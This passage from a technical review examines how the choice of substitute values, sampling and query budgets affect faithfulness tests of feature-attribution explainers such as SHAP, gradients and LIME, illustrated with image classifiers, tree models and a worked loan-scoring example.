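Ranking features by weight gives the highest sum, which is the worst deletion score, but it would give the lowest sum if the tester subtracted the noise instead of adding it. The same reversal occurs when the proposition is extended to insertion. If the noise were centred on zero, the average output would not change, and every ranking would tie.

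For a linear model, the ideal order of features depends on the products of weights and values when the substitute is zero, but on the weights alone when the substitute is the feature's own value plus noise. An explainer that ranks features by one of these quantities will generally misrank them when the test calls for the other, although both describe the model exactly.

### The ImageNet experiment

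Picard and colleagues then tested whether the choice of substitute mattered as much for a real network. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and computed deletion scores for over 15 explainers on more than 2,000 validation images. They repeated the test with different substitutes, from a list of 11:

- single colours: black (zero), the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, or a random colour;
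- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- versions of the image with one part of its frequency content scrambled, either the strength of the components or their alignment.

The ranking of the explainers changed so much with the substitute that the paper calls deletion unreliable for comparing them. It also warns that someone could choose a substitute to make a favoured method win. The paper plots each explainer's rank but gives no single figure for the changes, such as an average rank correlation. A second experiment used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. With nine substitutes and 6,000 explanations, its deletion rankings were just as unstable.

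The experiment shows that the verdict can change a great deal across a wide range of substitutes, but it does not show how much the verdict changes between two sensible ones. Picard and colleagues devised some of the 11 substitutes themselves as naive options that a tester might try, and few testers would seriously consider scrambling an image's frequencies. The uniform noise in the experiment also differs from the noise in their proposition because it replaces a pixel's value instead of adding to it. On the three-feature model, replacing each value with a random number between 0 and 1 gives average drops of 2, 4.5 and 1. Gradient times input ranks the features by the size of these drops and the gradient does not, so the proposition does not predict which explainer should score best with this substitute.

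Picard and colleagues also tested the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues had introduced this measure to make rankings depend less on the substitute, and found that it did. With 12 explainers and 10 substitutes, Picard's team found that the rankings still changed with the substitute. They attribute the difference in results to the substitutes in the earlier tests, none of which removed much information from the image.

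### Why insertion looks more stable

In a test with 14,000 explanations on ResNet50, insertion rankings changed much less across the substitutes than deletion rankings did. But on linear models, insertion depends on the substitute just as much as deletion does, so its stability on ResNet50 must have another cause and may not be a reason to prefer insertion.

At each step, Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the network's internal response to the altered image and its nearest response to a training image. A large distance means the altered image is out of distribution. About 80% of the insertion score came, on average, from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still reasonably close to the training images by this measure.

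The difference comes from where each curve starts. A deletion curve starts with the real photograph, and much of its area builds up while most of the photograph is intact. An insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of substitute values, so the first pixels an explainer restores go into a picture unlike anything in the training data. According to Picard and colleagues, the explainers that do best are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. An explainer that does this well with one substitute may do so with most of them, in which case the ranking would stay stable without measuring faithfulness.

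This account fits the measurements, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. A direct test would vary only how strange the starting image is and check whether the rankings become less stable. The vision transformer complicates the account because its insertion rankings depended more on the substitute than ResNet50's did. Picard and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training may explain this. Whatever the cause, agreement between substitutes is weak evidence for a score when most of it comes from images on which the model's output may be arbitrary.

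### Removing information and keeping the image realistic

Picard and colleagues require a good substitute to remove the information in the pixels it replaces and to keep the image familiar to the network. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities, fell on average as the substitute filled the image. They measured familiarity with the same nearest-neighbour distance as before.

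None of the existing substitutes removed enough information while keeping the image familiar. Those that removed more information produced stranger images. Picard and colleagues also gave ResNet50 images consisting only of a plain substitute, and it confidently assigned some of them to a class. A patch that looks blank to a person can therefore be evidence for a class.

A generative model can replace the removed pixels with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues argue that this may restore the information the tester wanted to remove. They use the example of a classifier that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. A correct explanation gives the snow the highest attribution. When the tester removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the photograph to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. In another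 example, one explainer selected scattered pixels and another selected a coherent region. The generative model reconstructed nearly the same content in both cases, so the deletion scores were identical. Picard and colleagues therefore require a substitute that does not depend on the image being tested.

They propose a substitute image made for one particular network. An optimization procedure adjusts the image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. If they reached zero, the last layer's output would depend only on its built-in constants, so the image would contribute no evidence for any class. To keep the image from looking like random noise, the procedure fixes the strength of each frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the claim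 that no single substitute is free of evidence for all of them.

This substitute removed information more efficiently than the existing ones while staying closer to the training images. Its limits are considerable, though:

- The optimization may not find the best image. Picard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which applies to the whole family of techniques they drew on.
- The good results are partly built in. The procedure pushes the network's internal activations towards zero, and both of the measurements depend on those activations.
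- A more realistic substitute does not necessarily give a truer ranking. The experiments do not check whether explainers that do well with the new substitute are more faithful, for example on a model with known attributions.
- The method needs access to the inside of a neural network. An auditor who can only query a lender's model can't use it, and it has no direct equivalent for the tree-based models common in lending.

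Other remedies for unrealistic inputs either change how the tester replaces removed feature values or retrain the model. With any of them, the tester must still choose which question the test should answer, because tests on the three-feature model give contradictory verdicts even though its formula is equally valid for every possible input.

### When the explainer and the test use the same reference

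Most explainers compare each feature with a reference value of their own. The software often sets this value by default, so a user may never see it. Xu and colleagues show that changing the reference can greatly change the attributions. They used one price model to compute Shapley attributions for a house of 1,360 square feet. The attribution for floor area was about −$97,000 with marginal draws and about −$316,000 with conditional draws.

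On a linear model, each explainer therefore has a substitute with which it can't lose.

| Explainer | Its own reference | Substitute that matches it on a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | None: they measure the slope at or near the input | The same offset from every feature's own value |
| Gradient times input | Zero | Zero |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline input its user chose | The same baseline |
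| Occlusion | The value that covers the feature | The same value |
| SHAP with marginal draws | The background data | The mean of the background data |

If the tester's substitute value matches the explainer's reference value, the explainer has already calculated the numbers that the test measures. The comparison is circular because the explainer scores well by sharing an assumption with the test, while a second explainer with a different reference scores badly without being wrong. The explainers that minimize infidelity in Yeh and colleagues' results benefit from the same kind of match.

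Experiments on real networks show signs of this. Sturmfels and colleagues computed integrated gradients with several references for 1,000 correctly classified images, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred version of the image. References drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most others, but the blurred reference did equally well when the test also used blurring. They ask whether the uniform reference would improve similarly if the test used uniform noise, but they did not run that experiment. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one network and one blur setting.

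The same issue applies to comparisons that SHAP wins. Hama and colleagues compared six explainers on house prices in Bangalore and on particle-collision data from CERN. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, did best overall, with integrated gradients close behind and much faster to compute. Both methods explain the change between two inputs, and the test moved features between the same two inputs. Plain gradients use only one of them. The comparison is a fair way to find a good ranking for those two inputs, but it doesn't show that SHAP would win with a different reference input.

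When features interact, an attribution method that uses the same reference as the test is not guaranteed to score best. Hama and colleagues show this with a small construction. With one choice of numbers, replacing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 3, feature 2 alone by 2, and feature 3 alone by 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap, so replacing both lowers the output by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley value splits this 1.5 difference equally between them, which gives the three features attributions of 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

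| Order | Drop after one feature | After two | After three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Shapley value (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Alternative (1, 3, 2) | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The alternative order does better because feature 2 adds little once feature 1 is gone. The Shapley value averages over all orders, while a deletion curve follows only one. Hama and colleagues consider neither wrong, because the two are defined differently.

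### When a match is legitimate

Testers need not avoid substitutes that match the explanation's reference value. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which can only be judged against a definite claim. A SHAP attribution of 15 for missed payments means that this feature accounts for 15 points of the difference from the average. Using the average as the substitute tests that claim. Using zero tests a different one, like checking a height above sea level by measuring from the street.

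The loan notice shows how a mismatch can penalize the right explanation. Suppose the lender wants to tell the refused applicant, who scored 76, how their application differs from one that would barely have passed. The lender picks a reference applicant with an income of 44, a debt of 22 and one missed payment, whose risk score is exactly 60.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Contribution compared with the average | Contribution compared with the borderline applicant |
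|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Debt | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | | 31 | 16 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, it should list missed payments and debt. When an auditor substitutes average values, its comprehensiveness is 21, compared with 25 for a notice listing missed payments and income, so the lender's notice appears less faithful. When the auditor substitutes the borderline applicant's values, the scores are 14 and 12, and the lender's notice appears more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the passing score for such notices, because the applicant needs to know where the application fell short of approval. They point out that the Wells Fargo researchers' method allows this, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

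Hama and colleagues make a similar point about images. Restoring pixels to a blurred photograph may show that a classification depends on many of them. Replacing pixels with those of a nearly identical image that an attacker has altered just enough to fool the network may show that only a few need to change. The tests give different answers about how many pixels matter, but each answer is correct for the substitute image used.

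This defence works only when someone has a reason for asking the shared question beyond the explainer's default settings. Even then, a pass may be only weak evidence for the explanation. On a linear model, a correctly computed SHAP explanation will always score 1.00 when the mean is the substitute value, so the test can catch a programming error or a poor approximation but can't independently support SHAP. A failure is more informative, because when the references match, a difference in the question can't explain it.

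The defence is weakest when a tester ranks explainers that have different references. With the mean as the substitute, SHAP beats the gradient in the three-feature example only because SHAP also measures from the mean. For a fairer comparison, the tester can first give every explainer the same reference by running integrated gradients from the mean, computing SHAP against the mean, and multiplying each gradient by the feature's distance from the mean. On the three-feature model, each explainer then scores the features 0, 3 and 2, so they tie. On a model with curves or interactions, the explainers can still differ, but those differences are not due to the choice of reference.

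## What random replacement costs with hundreds of features

Giving every explainer the same reference makes a comparison fairer, but the tester may still choose an unlucky value. With random replacement, the tester instead draws many substitutes for a feature from the data and averages the resulting changes in output. Each draw requires another run of the model, called a query, and a test with hundreds of features can need millions of queries.

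### Why average over many values

Suppose a lender's decision tree adds 20 points to the risk score of anyone with a missed payment. The tree stores this rule as a threshold, adding the points for any value of 0.5 or more. The average number of missed payments in the lender's records is 0.5. If a tester substitutes this average for an applicant with two missed payments, the score doesn't change. If the average were 0.49, the score would drop by 20. Neither result means much, because nobody can have a fraction of a missed payment.

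Suppose that 70% of past applicants have no missed payments. Random draws give a drop of 20 in 70% of cases and no drop in the rest, for an average drop of 14. A small change in the records would barely affect this average.

The test runs as before, except that each feature gets K substitutes instead of one. The tester picks K records at random from the data, copies only feature i's value from each record in turn into the input x, and averages the K drops.

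In symbols, if z₁ to z_K are the drawn values,

average drop of feature i = (1/K) × sum over k of [ f(x) − f(x with feature i set to z_k) ]

Averaging over random replacements estimates the expected drop from a marginal draw. On a linear model, replacing values with the mean gives the same result with less work. Random replacement is useful when the model has curves, thresholds or interactions. The tester must still choose which group to draw from, because drawing from all past applicants and drawing only from approved ones will give different averages.

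### Counting the queries

Replacing one feature at a time takes one model query for each combination of feature, random draw and prediction. With 300 features, 100 draws and 1,000 predictions, that is 30 million queries. Using five fixed values instead of the 100 draws would take 1.5 million. Whether the difference matters depends on how fast the model runs.

| Substitutes per feature | Queries | Time at 0.01 ms per query | At 1 ms | At 100 ms |
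|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random draws | 30 million | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 35 days |
| 5 fixed values | 1.5 million | 15 seconds | 25 minutes | 42 hours |

These drops depend on the model and the substitutes but not on any explanation, so the tester can save them and compare them with every explainer's attributions. Testing ten explainers then takes no more queries than testing one. The same applies to scores that use random sets of features, such as faithfulness correlation and infidelity.

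Each explainer needs its own queries for a deletion curve, because its ranking determines which features are replaced together. With 300 steps and 100 draws per step, testing one explainer on 1,000 predictions takes 30 million queries, and testing ten takes about 300 million. Replacing 15 features at each step reduces this to 2 million queries per explainer, but the curve then doesn't depend on how the explainer ranked the features within each group of 15.

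A set of 300 features has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, a 91-digit number, so any score based on subsets has to use a sample of them. This sampling is a second source of randomness, besides the draws of substitute values.

### Sampling error and swapped pairs

The average drop over random draws differs a little each time the tester repeats the test. Its typical error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of the individual drops divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

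Suppose each feature's drop varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two features have true average drops of 3.0 and 2.5 points, and the tester draws their substitutes independently. The third column below gives the chance that the estimates rank these two features in the wrong order. The fourth gives the approximate single-feature correlation that a perfect explanation would get if the true drops of the 300 features had a standard deviation of 1 point.

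| Draws per feature | Standard error | Chance of a swap | Score of a perfect explanation | Queries for 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 36% | 0.71 | 30 million |
| 400 | 0.5 | 24% | 0.89 | 120 million |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.98 | 750 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.995 | 3 billion |

300 features form 44,850 pairs, and noise can swap the order of any pair. If it swaps 5% of them, about 2,240 pairs are in the wrong order, and Kendall's rank correlation, which counts such pairs, falls from 1 to 0.90 for a perfect explanation. Large models often have many features with small, similar effects, and noise swaps these most easily.

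Testing more predictions doesn't correct the scores in the fourth column. Noise lowers the correlation for nearly every prediction, so the average over 1,000 predictions is also too low. Comparisons between explainers are less affected, because the same noisy drops reduce every explainer's correlation by roughly the same factor. A score of 0.71 could therefore badly understate an explainer's faithfulness even when the test correctly ranks it above another explainer.

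### Putting an interval around the estimate

Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, shows how to estimate this uncertainty from the draws. The paper measures how much a model's average prediction error over a dataset grows when random values replace one feature. The same statistics apply to a feature's effect on a single prediction, although that is a different quantity.

For one prediction, the tester treats the K drops as a sample and computes

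95% interval = average drop ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the drops / √K)

For the applicant refused by the linear loan model, each drop has a standard deviation of 10 points if missed payments have a standard deviation of 1 in the records and income has one of 20. With 100 draws, the interval would be about 13 to 17 for missed payments and about 8 to 12 for income, if the estimates equalled the true values of 15 and 10. The tester could then be fairly confident that missed payments had the larger effect. To separate two features whose drops differ by 0.5 points, the tester would need about 3,100 draws for each. The multiplier of 1.96 is accurate for samples of about 100 or more, but with five draws it should be 2.78.

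Merrick distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a dataset-wide average. If the tester cares only about the records at hand, the uncertainty comes from the replacement draws. The tester averages over all the records in each round of draws and calculates a confidence interval from those averages. If the records also represent future applicants, the interval must also account for the chance that other records would have produced a different average. In that case, Merrick treats each combination of record and draw as a separate observation.

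That second interval can be too narrow when each record has several draws, because the draws for one record are not independent observations of the population. Adding draws would shrink the interval's width towards zero even if the dataset had only 20 records. It is safer to average each record's draws first and treat those averages as the sample. The paper's printed estimator also subtracts in the opposite order from its definition, so code that follows it will give important features negative scores unless the sign is flipped.

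### A test without random draws

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025), an AAAI workshop paper, measures how much time a tester can save by avoiding randomness. It compares infidelity with a new score, directed prediction change (DPC). Its version of infidelity adds random noise to the input's own values instead of drawing values from the data, but it has the same sampling problem.

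They timed both scores on a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using one A100 graphics processor.

| | Infidelity | DPC |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | 640 | 40 |
| Mean running time | 4,925 seconds | 594 seconds |
| Median running time | 5,714 seconds | 577 seconds |

DPC was 8.3 times faster than infidelity by the mean and 9.9 times faster by the median. The gain is smaller than the 16-fold difference in evaluations, partly because the DPC code lacked some of the batching used for infidelity. Iselborn and colleagues also estimated infidelity repeatedly from samples of 20 to 640 perturbations. The error ranges overlapped so heavily that explainers were hard to tell apart without many evaluations. The true uncertainty is larger than their estimate because they drew all the samples from the same pool of 640.

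DPC is a modified deletion curve with the mean as the substitute. The modification deals with a problem that gradients have in ordinary deletion tests. On the loan model, the gradient for missed payments is positive, and substituting the average for an applicant with none raises the score. An ordinary deletion curve counts that rise against the gradient, although the gradient predicted it correctly. DPC multiplies the change in output at each step by two signs:

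directed change = sign(aᵢ) × sign(substitute − xᵢ) × [ output after the step − output before it ]

The result is positive whenever the output moves in the direction the gradient predicted. The printed formula uses the sign of the feature's new value, which is always zero when the substitute is zero, but the accompanying text describes the direction of the change. The tester runs the curve twice, once with the most important features first and once with them last, and scores the gap between the curves. With 20 steps each way, this takes 40 evaluations.

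DPC always gives the same explanation the same score, but that score still depends on a single substitute. DPC corrects the direction of each change, but the size of the change still depends on how far the feature is from its mean. In the three-feature model f = 4a + b + 2c, feature a has the largest weight but is already at its mean. The gradient ranks a first, so the running totals of its directed changes are 0, 2 and 5. SHAP ranks a last and gets 3, 5 and 5, which is better, even though DPC is designed to evaluate explainers like the gradient. Averaging over many inputs reduces this problem, and the gradient scored best on the linear models in the experiments. Unlike infidelity, DPC also doesn't check the sizes of the attributions.

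The saving in queries is also smaller than it looks in two situations that matter for large tests:

- **Many features.** The credit dataset in the study had 20 features, so 20 steps were enough to replace each one separately. With 300 features, separate steps in both directions would take 600 evaluations, nearly as many as infidelity. The alternative is to replace 15 features per step and use the signs of their summed attributions and changes, which can combine features that moved in opposite directions. Iselborn and colleagues suggest this as one reason why DPC is less accurate on images.
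- **Many explanations of the same input.** DPC needs new evaluations for each ranking, while infidelity can reuse its 640 outputs for every explanation. With more than 16 explanations per input, infidelity therefore needs fewer evaluations. The study compared 1,536 settings of LIME on each image model, which would take DPC 61,440 evaluations per image if every setting gave a different ranking.

Iselborn and colleagues claim that DPC measures the same property as infidelity, but their evidence is mixed. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so agreement between them appears as a negative correlation. Without LIME, the rank correlations on the four models ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. Across LIME settings, they were −0.83 and −0.64 on two models, −0.07 on a third and +0.70 on the fourth, where settings that did better on one score tended to do worse on the other. Iselborn and colleagues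 attribute the disagreement to outliers and the narrow range of the infidelity scores, and count it in favour of DPC. They may be right, but without known correct attributions the experiment can't show which score is closer to the truth.

### When random replacement is affordable

Thirty million queries can take a long time on a slow model but very little on a fast one. The altered inputs do not depend on each other, so a tester with direct access to the model can process thousands of them in one batch. Testing fewer predictions also reduces the number of queries. Checking one disputed refusal with 300 features and 100 draws per feature takes 30,000 queries, or 30 seconds at one millisecond each. The same check takes much longer for an auditor who has to send requests one at a time to a lender's server with a daily limit.

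Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, used 10,000 random replacement values to test SHAP explanations of a BMW model that recommends how much of a repair bill to cover after the warranty ends. The model uses boosted decision trees and has 26 features, and they computed deletion curves for 578 test cases. If they ran the model on every draw at every step, each full set of curves took about 150 million queries. Prediction error rose as they removed features and then levelled off, which they took as confirmation that the explanations were faithful. But the curves include no random ranking for comparison, so the large number of draws made the measurement precise but did not make the test strong.

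#### Fewer draws for averaged scores

Some scores do not need many draws per prediction. A deletion score is an average of outputs, so errors from separate draws tend to cancel when the tester averages over predictions. With 1,000 predictions, one fresh reference record per prediction can give a useful average. This takes 300,000 queries per explainer for 300-step curves, or 20,000 for 20-step curves. Using the same record for every explainer on a given prediction also removes some of the noise from the comparison. Averaging over predictions doesn't correct the error in correlation scores, because noise lowers the correlation for each prediction.

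#### Exact calculation for tree models

For models built from decision trees, the tester can sometimes calculate the expected drop exactly instead of sampling. In the missed-payments tree, 70% of past applicants fall below the threshold and 30% fall above it. The expected number of extra points after a random replacement is therefore 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the expected drop is 20 − 6 = 14.

*Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. Its three-step method calculates a version of the prediction gap that averages the squared change in output, because the usual absolute change is hard to calculate exactly.

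1. For each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree, find the range of values of each feature that leads there.
2. For each pair of leaves, calculate the probability that an altered input reaches both. If the tester alters the features independently, this is the product of one probability per feature.
3. Combine these probabilities with the values at the leaves to get the average squared change.

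The method allows any distribution of changes, as long as the features change independently and the tester can calculate the probability that a change falls in a given range. It therefore works with marginal draws but not conditional ones. The plain expected drop is easier to compute because it needs only the probability of reaching each leaf, not pairs of leaves.

Gajewski and colleagues compared the exact method with sampling on models that predict wine quality, house prices and the severity of Parkinson's disease. Given about the same running time as the exact method, sampling had an average error of 6% to 16% on single trees and about 1% to 2% on ensembles of up to 40 trees. Exact calculation is therefore most useful for small models or when the tester needs very high precision. Its running time grows with the square of the number of tree nodes, so an ensemble 25 times as large would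 take about 625 times as long. Each query would take at most about 25 times as long.

The study also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the draws evenly instead of picking them at random. In the same running time, this reduced the error on the ensembles to between 0.1% and 0.4%. The datasets had only 8 to 17 features, so the study did not test how well evenly spread draws work when hundreds of features are changed together. For a single feature, spreading the draws evenly amounts to using its quantiles, which a tester can also choose as fixed substitutes.

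#### A few real reference records

Another way to reduce the number of queries is to use the same small set of real records for every prediction. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, did this for a model that uses 79 attributes to predict whether a patient will develop arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. They sampled ten patients as references and tested explanations for 3,670 cases, replacing up to ten of the highest-ranked attributes with each reference patient's values. This takes 367,000 queries per ranking.

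The metric was the average drop in the predicted class's score, so higher is better. SHAP scored 0.378, a count of how often each attribute appeared in the model's active rules scored 0.299, the paper's own method scored 0.259, and LIME scored 0.225. A random ranking scored 0.039, and replacing the attributes that the paper's method ranked lowest scored 0.025. Ten references were clearly enough to separate all four explanations from chance.

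These results give weaker support for the order of the four methods. Umbrico and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.039 for their own method's lead over LIME. They calculated the interval by resampling the patients whose predictions they explained, so it does not include the uncertainty from the choice of ten references. Testing more patients would not reduce that uncertainty, because all patients share the same ten references.

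The study's results also suggest that the choice of reference records can affect SHAP's output. When Umbrico and colleagues computed SHAP five times, each with a different background of 30 records, the average rank correlation between two runs was only 0.592. Some of the disagreement probably came from SHAP's random sampling of feature subsets, which also changed between runs. Umbrico and colleagues also acknowledge that copying values from one patient to another can create medically implausible combinations.

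A tester can check the effect of the references without new queries by saving the results for each one separately. If SHAP still beats LIME on the first five references alone and on the other five alone, the result is less likely to depend on which ten patients the tester drew.

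## Choosing fixed substitute values: the mean, standard-deviation offsets and quantiles

A few well-chosen values can often replace hundreds of random draws. Suppose the tester holds every feature but one at the applicant's own values and varies the remaining one. The output then follows a curve, g(z), where z is the value of the varying feature. If the applicant's own value is x, the average drop over many random draws is

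average drop = g(x) − average of g(z) over the feature's distribution

One query gives g(x). Random replacement estimates the second term by sampling, while fixed substitutes estimate it with a weighted sum:

average of g(z) ≈ p₁g(s₁) + p₂g(s₂) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the substitute values, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their weights, which add up to 1. The simplest case uses only the mean, with a weight of 1.

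### What each fixed value asks

A tester may also want a particular value for its own sake, because it asks something that an average over draws does not.

| Substitute | What the tester is asking | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | How much does the output change if this feature is zero? | When zero is impossible, or means something specific |
| Mean | How does this value compare with the average? | When the output has a threshold near the mean, or no record has the mean value |
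| Median | How does this value compare with the middle record? | When the feature is skewed and the explainer measures from the mean |
| Minimum or maximum | How does this value compare with the lowest or highest on record? | When one outlier or typing error sets the extreme |
| Mean ± 1 standard deviation | How does the output vary over the feature's ordinary range? | When the feature is skewed or bounded |
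| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | How does the output vary towards the ends of the range? | When few or no records have such values |
| Quantiles | How does the output vary across the records? | When a rare extreme value has a large effect |
| Own value ± a fixed offset | How does the output respond to a change from here? | When the reader wants to know about the whole range |

The meaning of zero depends on how the software scales the data. Zero is the mean of a standardized feature but the minimum of a feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell which one a tester used if the tester reports only "zero". Sometimes the data preparation gives zero a natural meaning. *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification*, a study of brain haemorrhages on CT scans, used zero because the software had already set the background of each scan to zero. As a result, replacing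 a background pixel changes nothing.

"Mean" can be ambiguous too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists both the mean of a channel and the mean of a single instance as fixed values. An image's average colour varies from image to image, while a pixel's average over the training set is the same for every image.

The median is more typical than the mean for a skewed feature, but substituting it does not give the average drop over random draws, even on a linear model. In the lender's records, the median number of missed payments is 0. Substituting 0 for the refused applicant's value gives a drop of 20, while the SHAP attribution is 15.

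*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, standardized the images and then used extreme substitute values of −10 for "black" and 10 for "white". Both lie outside the range of intensities in the test images. The study also tried each image's own minimum, which is within that range.

In a linear model, replacing a feature's value x with −10 produces a drop equal to the feature's weight times (x + 10). If most pixels have values between −2 and 2, x + 10 is between 8 and 12 for those pixels, so the drops depend mainly on the weights and only slightly on the pixels' own values. An extreme substitute therefore makes the test close to a test of sensitivity. Inputs containing such a substitute are also out of distribution.

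### Offsets from the mean and offsets from the input's own value

A tester who offsets a feature by one standard deviation needs to specify whether the offset starts from the mean or from the input's own value. In the lender's records, income has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, so offsets from the mean give substitute values of 40 and 80 for every applicant. The refused applicant has an income of 40, and offsets from that value give 20 and 60.

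Offsets from the mean span the feature's distribution, so they can replace random draws. One of the substitute values may equal the applicant's own value, as 40 does here. Substituting 40 gives a drop of 0 and substituting 80 gives a drop of 20, so the average drop is 10, the same as SHAP's attribution.

Offsets from the own value test how sensitive the output is near this particular input. They also move with the input, so an applicant who already has an unusually high income gets an even higher one. The natural way to combine an equal step up and down of size h is to subtract:

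slope ≈ [ g(x + h) − g(x − h) ] / 2h

Averaging the two drops would not work, because they cancel on a linear model. The prediction gap, as Shanklin and colleagues define it, averages absolute changes under Gaussian noise instead of fixed steps. For a feature with weight w in a linear model, noise with standard deviation h gives an average absolute change of about 0.8|w|h, while fixed steps of h give exactly |w|h.

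Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested SHAP and LIME using fixed offsets from a feature's own value. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester states how the output should change when the input changes, then looks for violations. One expectation was that shifting a feature with a large attribution would change the prediction more than shifting a feature with a small attribution by the same amount.

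They trained 85 models on each of two tables, California house prices (8 features) and wine quality (11 features). They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, and tested each on 50 inputs. They standardized all the features, so an equal shift moved each one by the same number of standard deviations.

| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
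|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature failed to move the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attributions and changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the top two changes did not match the ratio of their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a rank correlation of about zero, so both explainers did much better than chance. The ratios matched much less often than the rankings. But some of SHAP's violations may come from a mismatch between the explainer and the test, like the one that gave a correct SHAP explanation −1.00 on the three-feature linear model. LIME's attributions are closer to slopes, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP on all three measures, which is consistent with such a mismatch but doesn't prove it.

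The models in the final sets were also all built from decision trees, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a small shift may have no effect. Spieker and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the size of the shift, which they chose from preliminary experiments and do not state.

### Why two or three values can be enough

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. The strength of a slope or a building depends on quantities they knew only roughly, and each calculation took a long time. Rosenblueth (1975), in *Point estimates for probability moments*, derived formulas that estimate the average and spread of a result from its values at two points. The US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-547* (1995) gives the simplest version, which for a symmetric distribution uses the mean plus and minus one standard deviation, with a weight of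 one half each.

This works because several powers of z, the number of standard deviations from the mean, have the same average over the two points as over the whole distribution. A polynomial is a sum of powers of z, each multiplied by a constant, so any set of points that gives the right average for each power also gives the right average for the polynomial.

| Power | Average over a normal distribution | Average over ±1, equal weights | Average over 0 and ±1.73, weighted 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
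|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| z⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z⁶ | 15 | 1 | 9 |

The pair gives the same averages of z, z² and z³ as random draws do, so it also gives the exact average of any polynomial of degree three or less. This holds for any symmetric distribution, not only the normal, because z² averages 1 by definition in these units and the positive and negative values of z and z³ cancel.

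The three-value rule matches the averages of the first five powers of z only for a normal distribution, because other distributions have a different average for z⁴. The exact offset is √3, or about 1.732. Both rules belong to Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a family of formulas for averaging a function over a normal distribution. A rule with n points is exact for polynomials up to degree 2n − 1. *Point-Estimate Method as Numerical Quadrature* (1999) shows that Rosenblueth's method is this kind of numerical integration, although some engineers had believed it was random sampling.

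A model's response is rarely an exact polynomial, but the rules also work well on other smooth curves. Suppose the predicted probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(1 − z)), the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. Its average over a standard normal distribution is about 0.303. The pair gives 0.310, the three-value rule gives 0.302, and the mean alone gives 0.269.

The weights matter as much as the values. A tester who adds the mean to the pair and gives all three values the same weight gets an average of 2/3 for z² instead of 1, which is worse than using the pair alone. Equal weights for the mean, ±1 and ±2 give an average of 2. To match the normal distribution up to degree five with these five values, the tester can use

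p = 1/2 for the mean, 1/6 for each of ±1, and 1/12 for each of ±2

These weights follow from requiring that they add up to 1 and that z² and z⁴ average 1 and 3.

No published faithfulness test appears to use the mean together with standard-deviation offsets from it on a model with hundreds of features. The case for the scheme therefore rests only on this mathematics, which applies much better to smooth responses than to thresholds.

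### Two worked responses

The following two curves show what the rules can do and where they fail. Both features have a normal distribution, in standard units.

In the first case, the output is z² and the input is at z = 2, so the original output is 4. In the second, the output jumps from 0 to 10 when z rises above 1.5, and the input is at z = 0. The original output is therefore 0 and replacing the feature can only raise it, so the last column gives the average rise. About 6.7% of random draws exceed 1.5, so their average rise is 0.67.

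| Substitutes | Average drop for z² | Average rise for the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Many random draws | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 0 |
| Mean ± 1, equal weights | 3.00 | 0 |
| Mean ± 2, equal weights | 0 | 5.00 |
| Mean and ± 1.73, weighted 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Mean, ± 1 and ± 2, equal weights | 2.00 | 2.00 |
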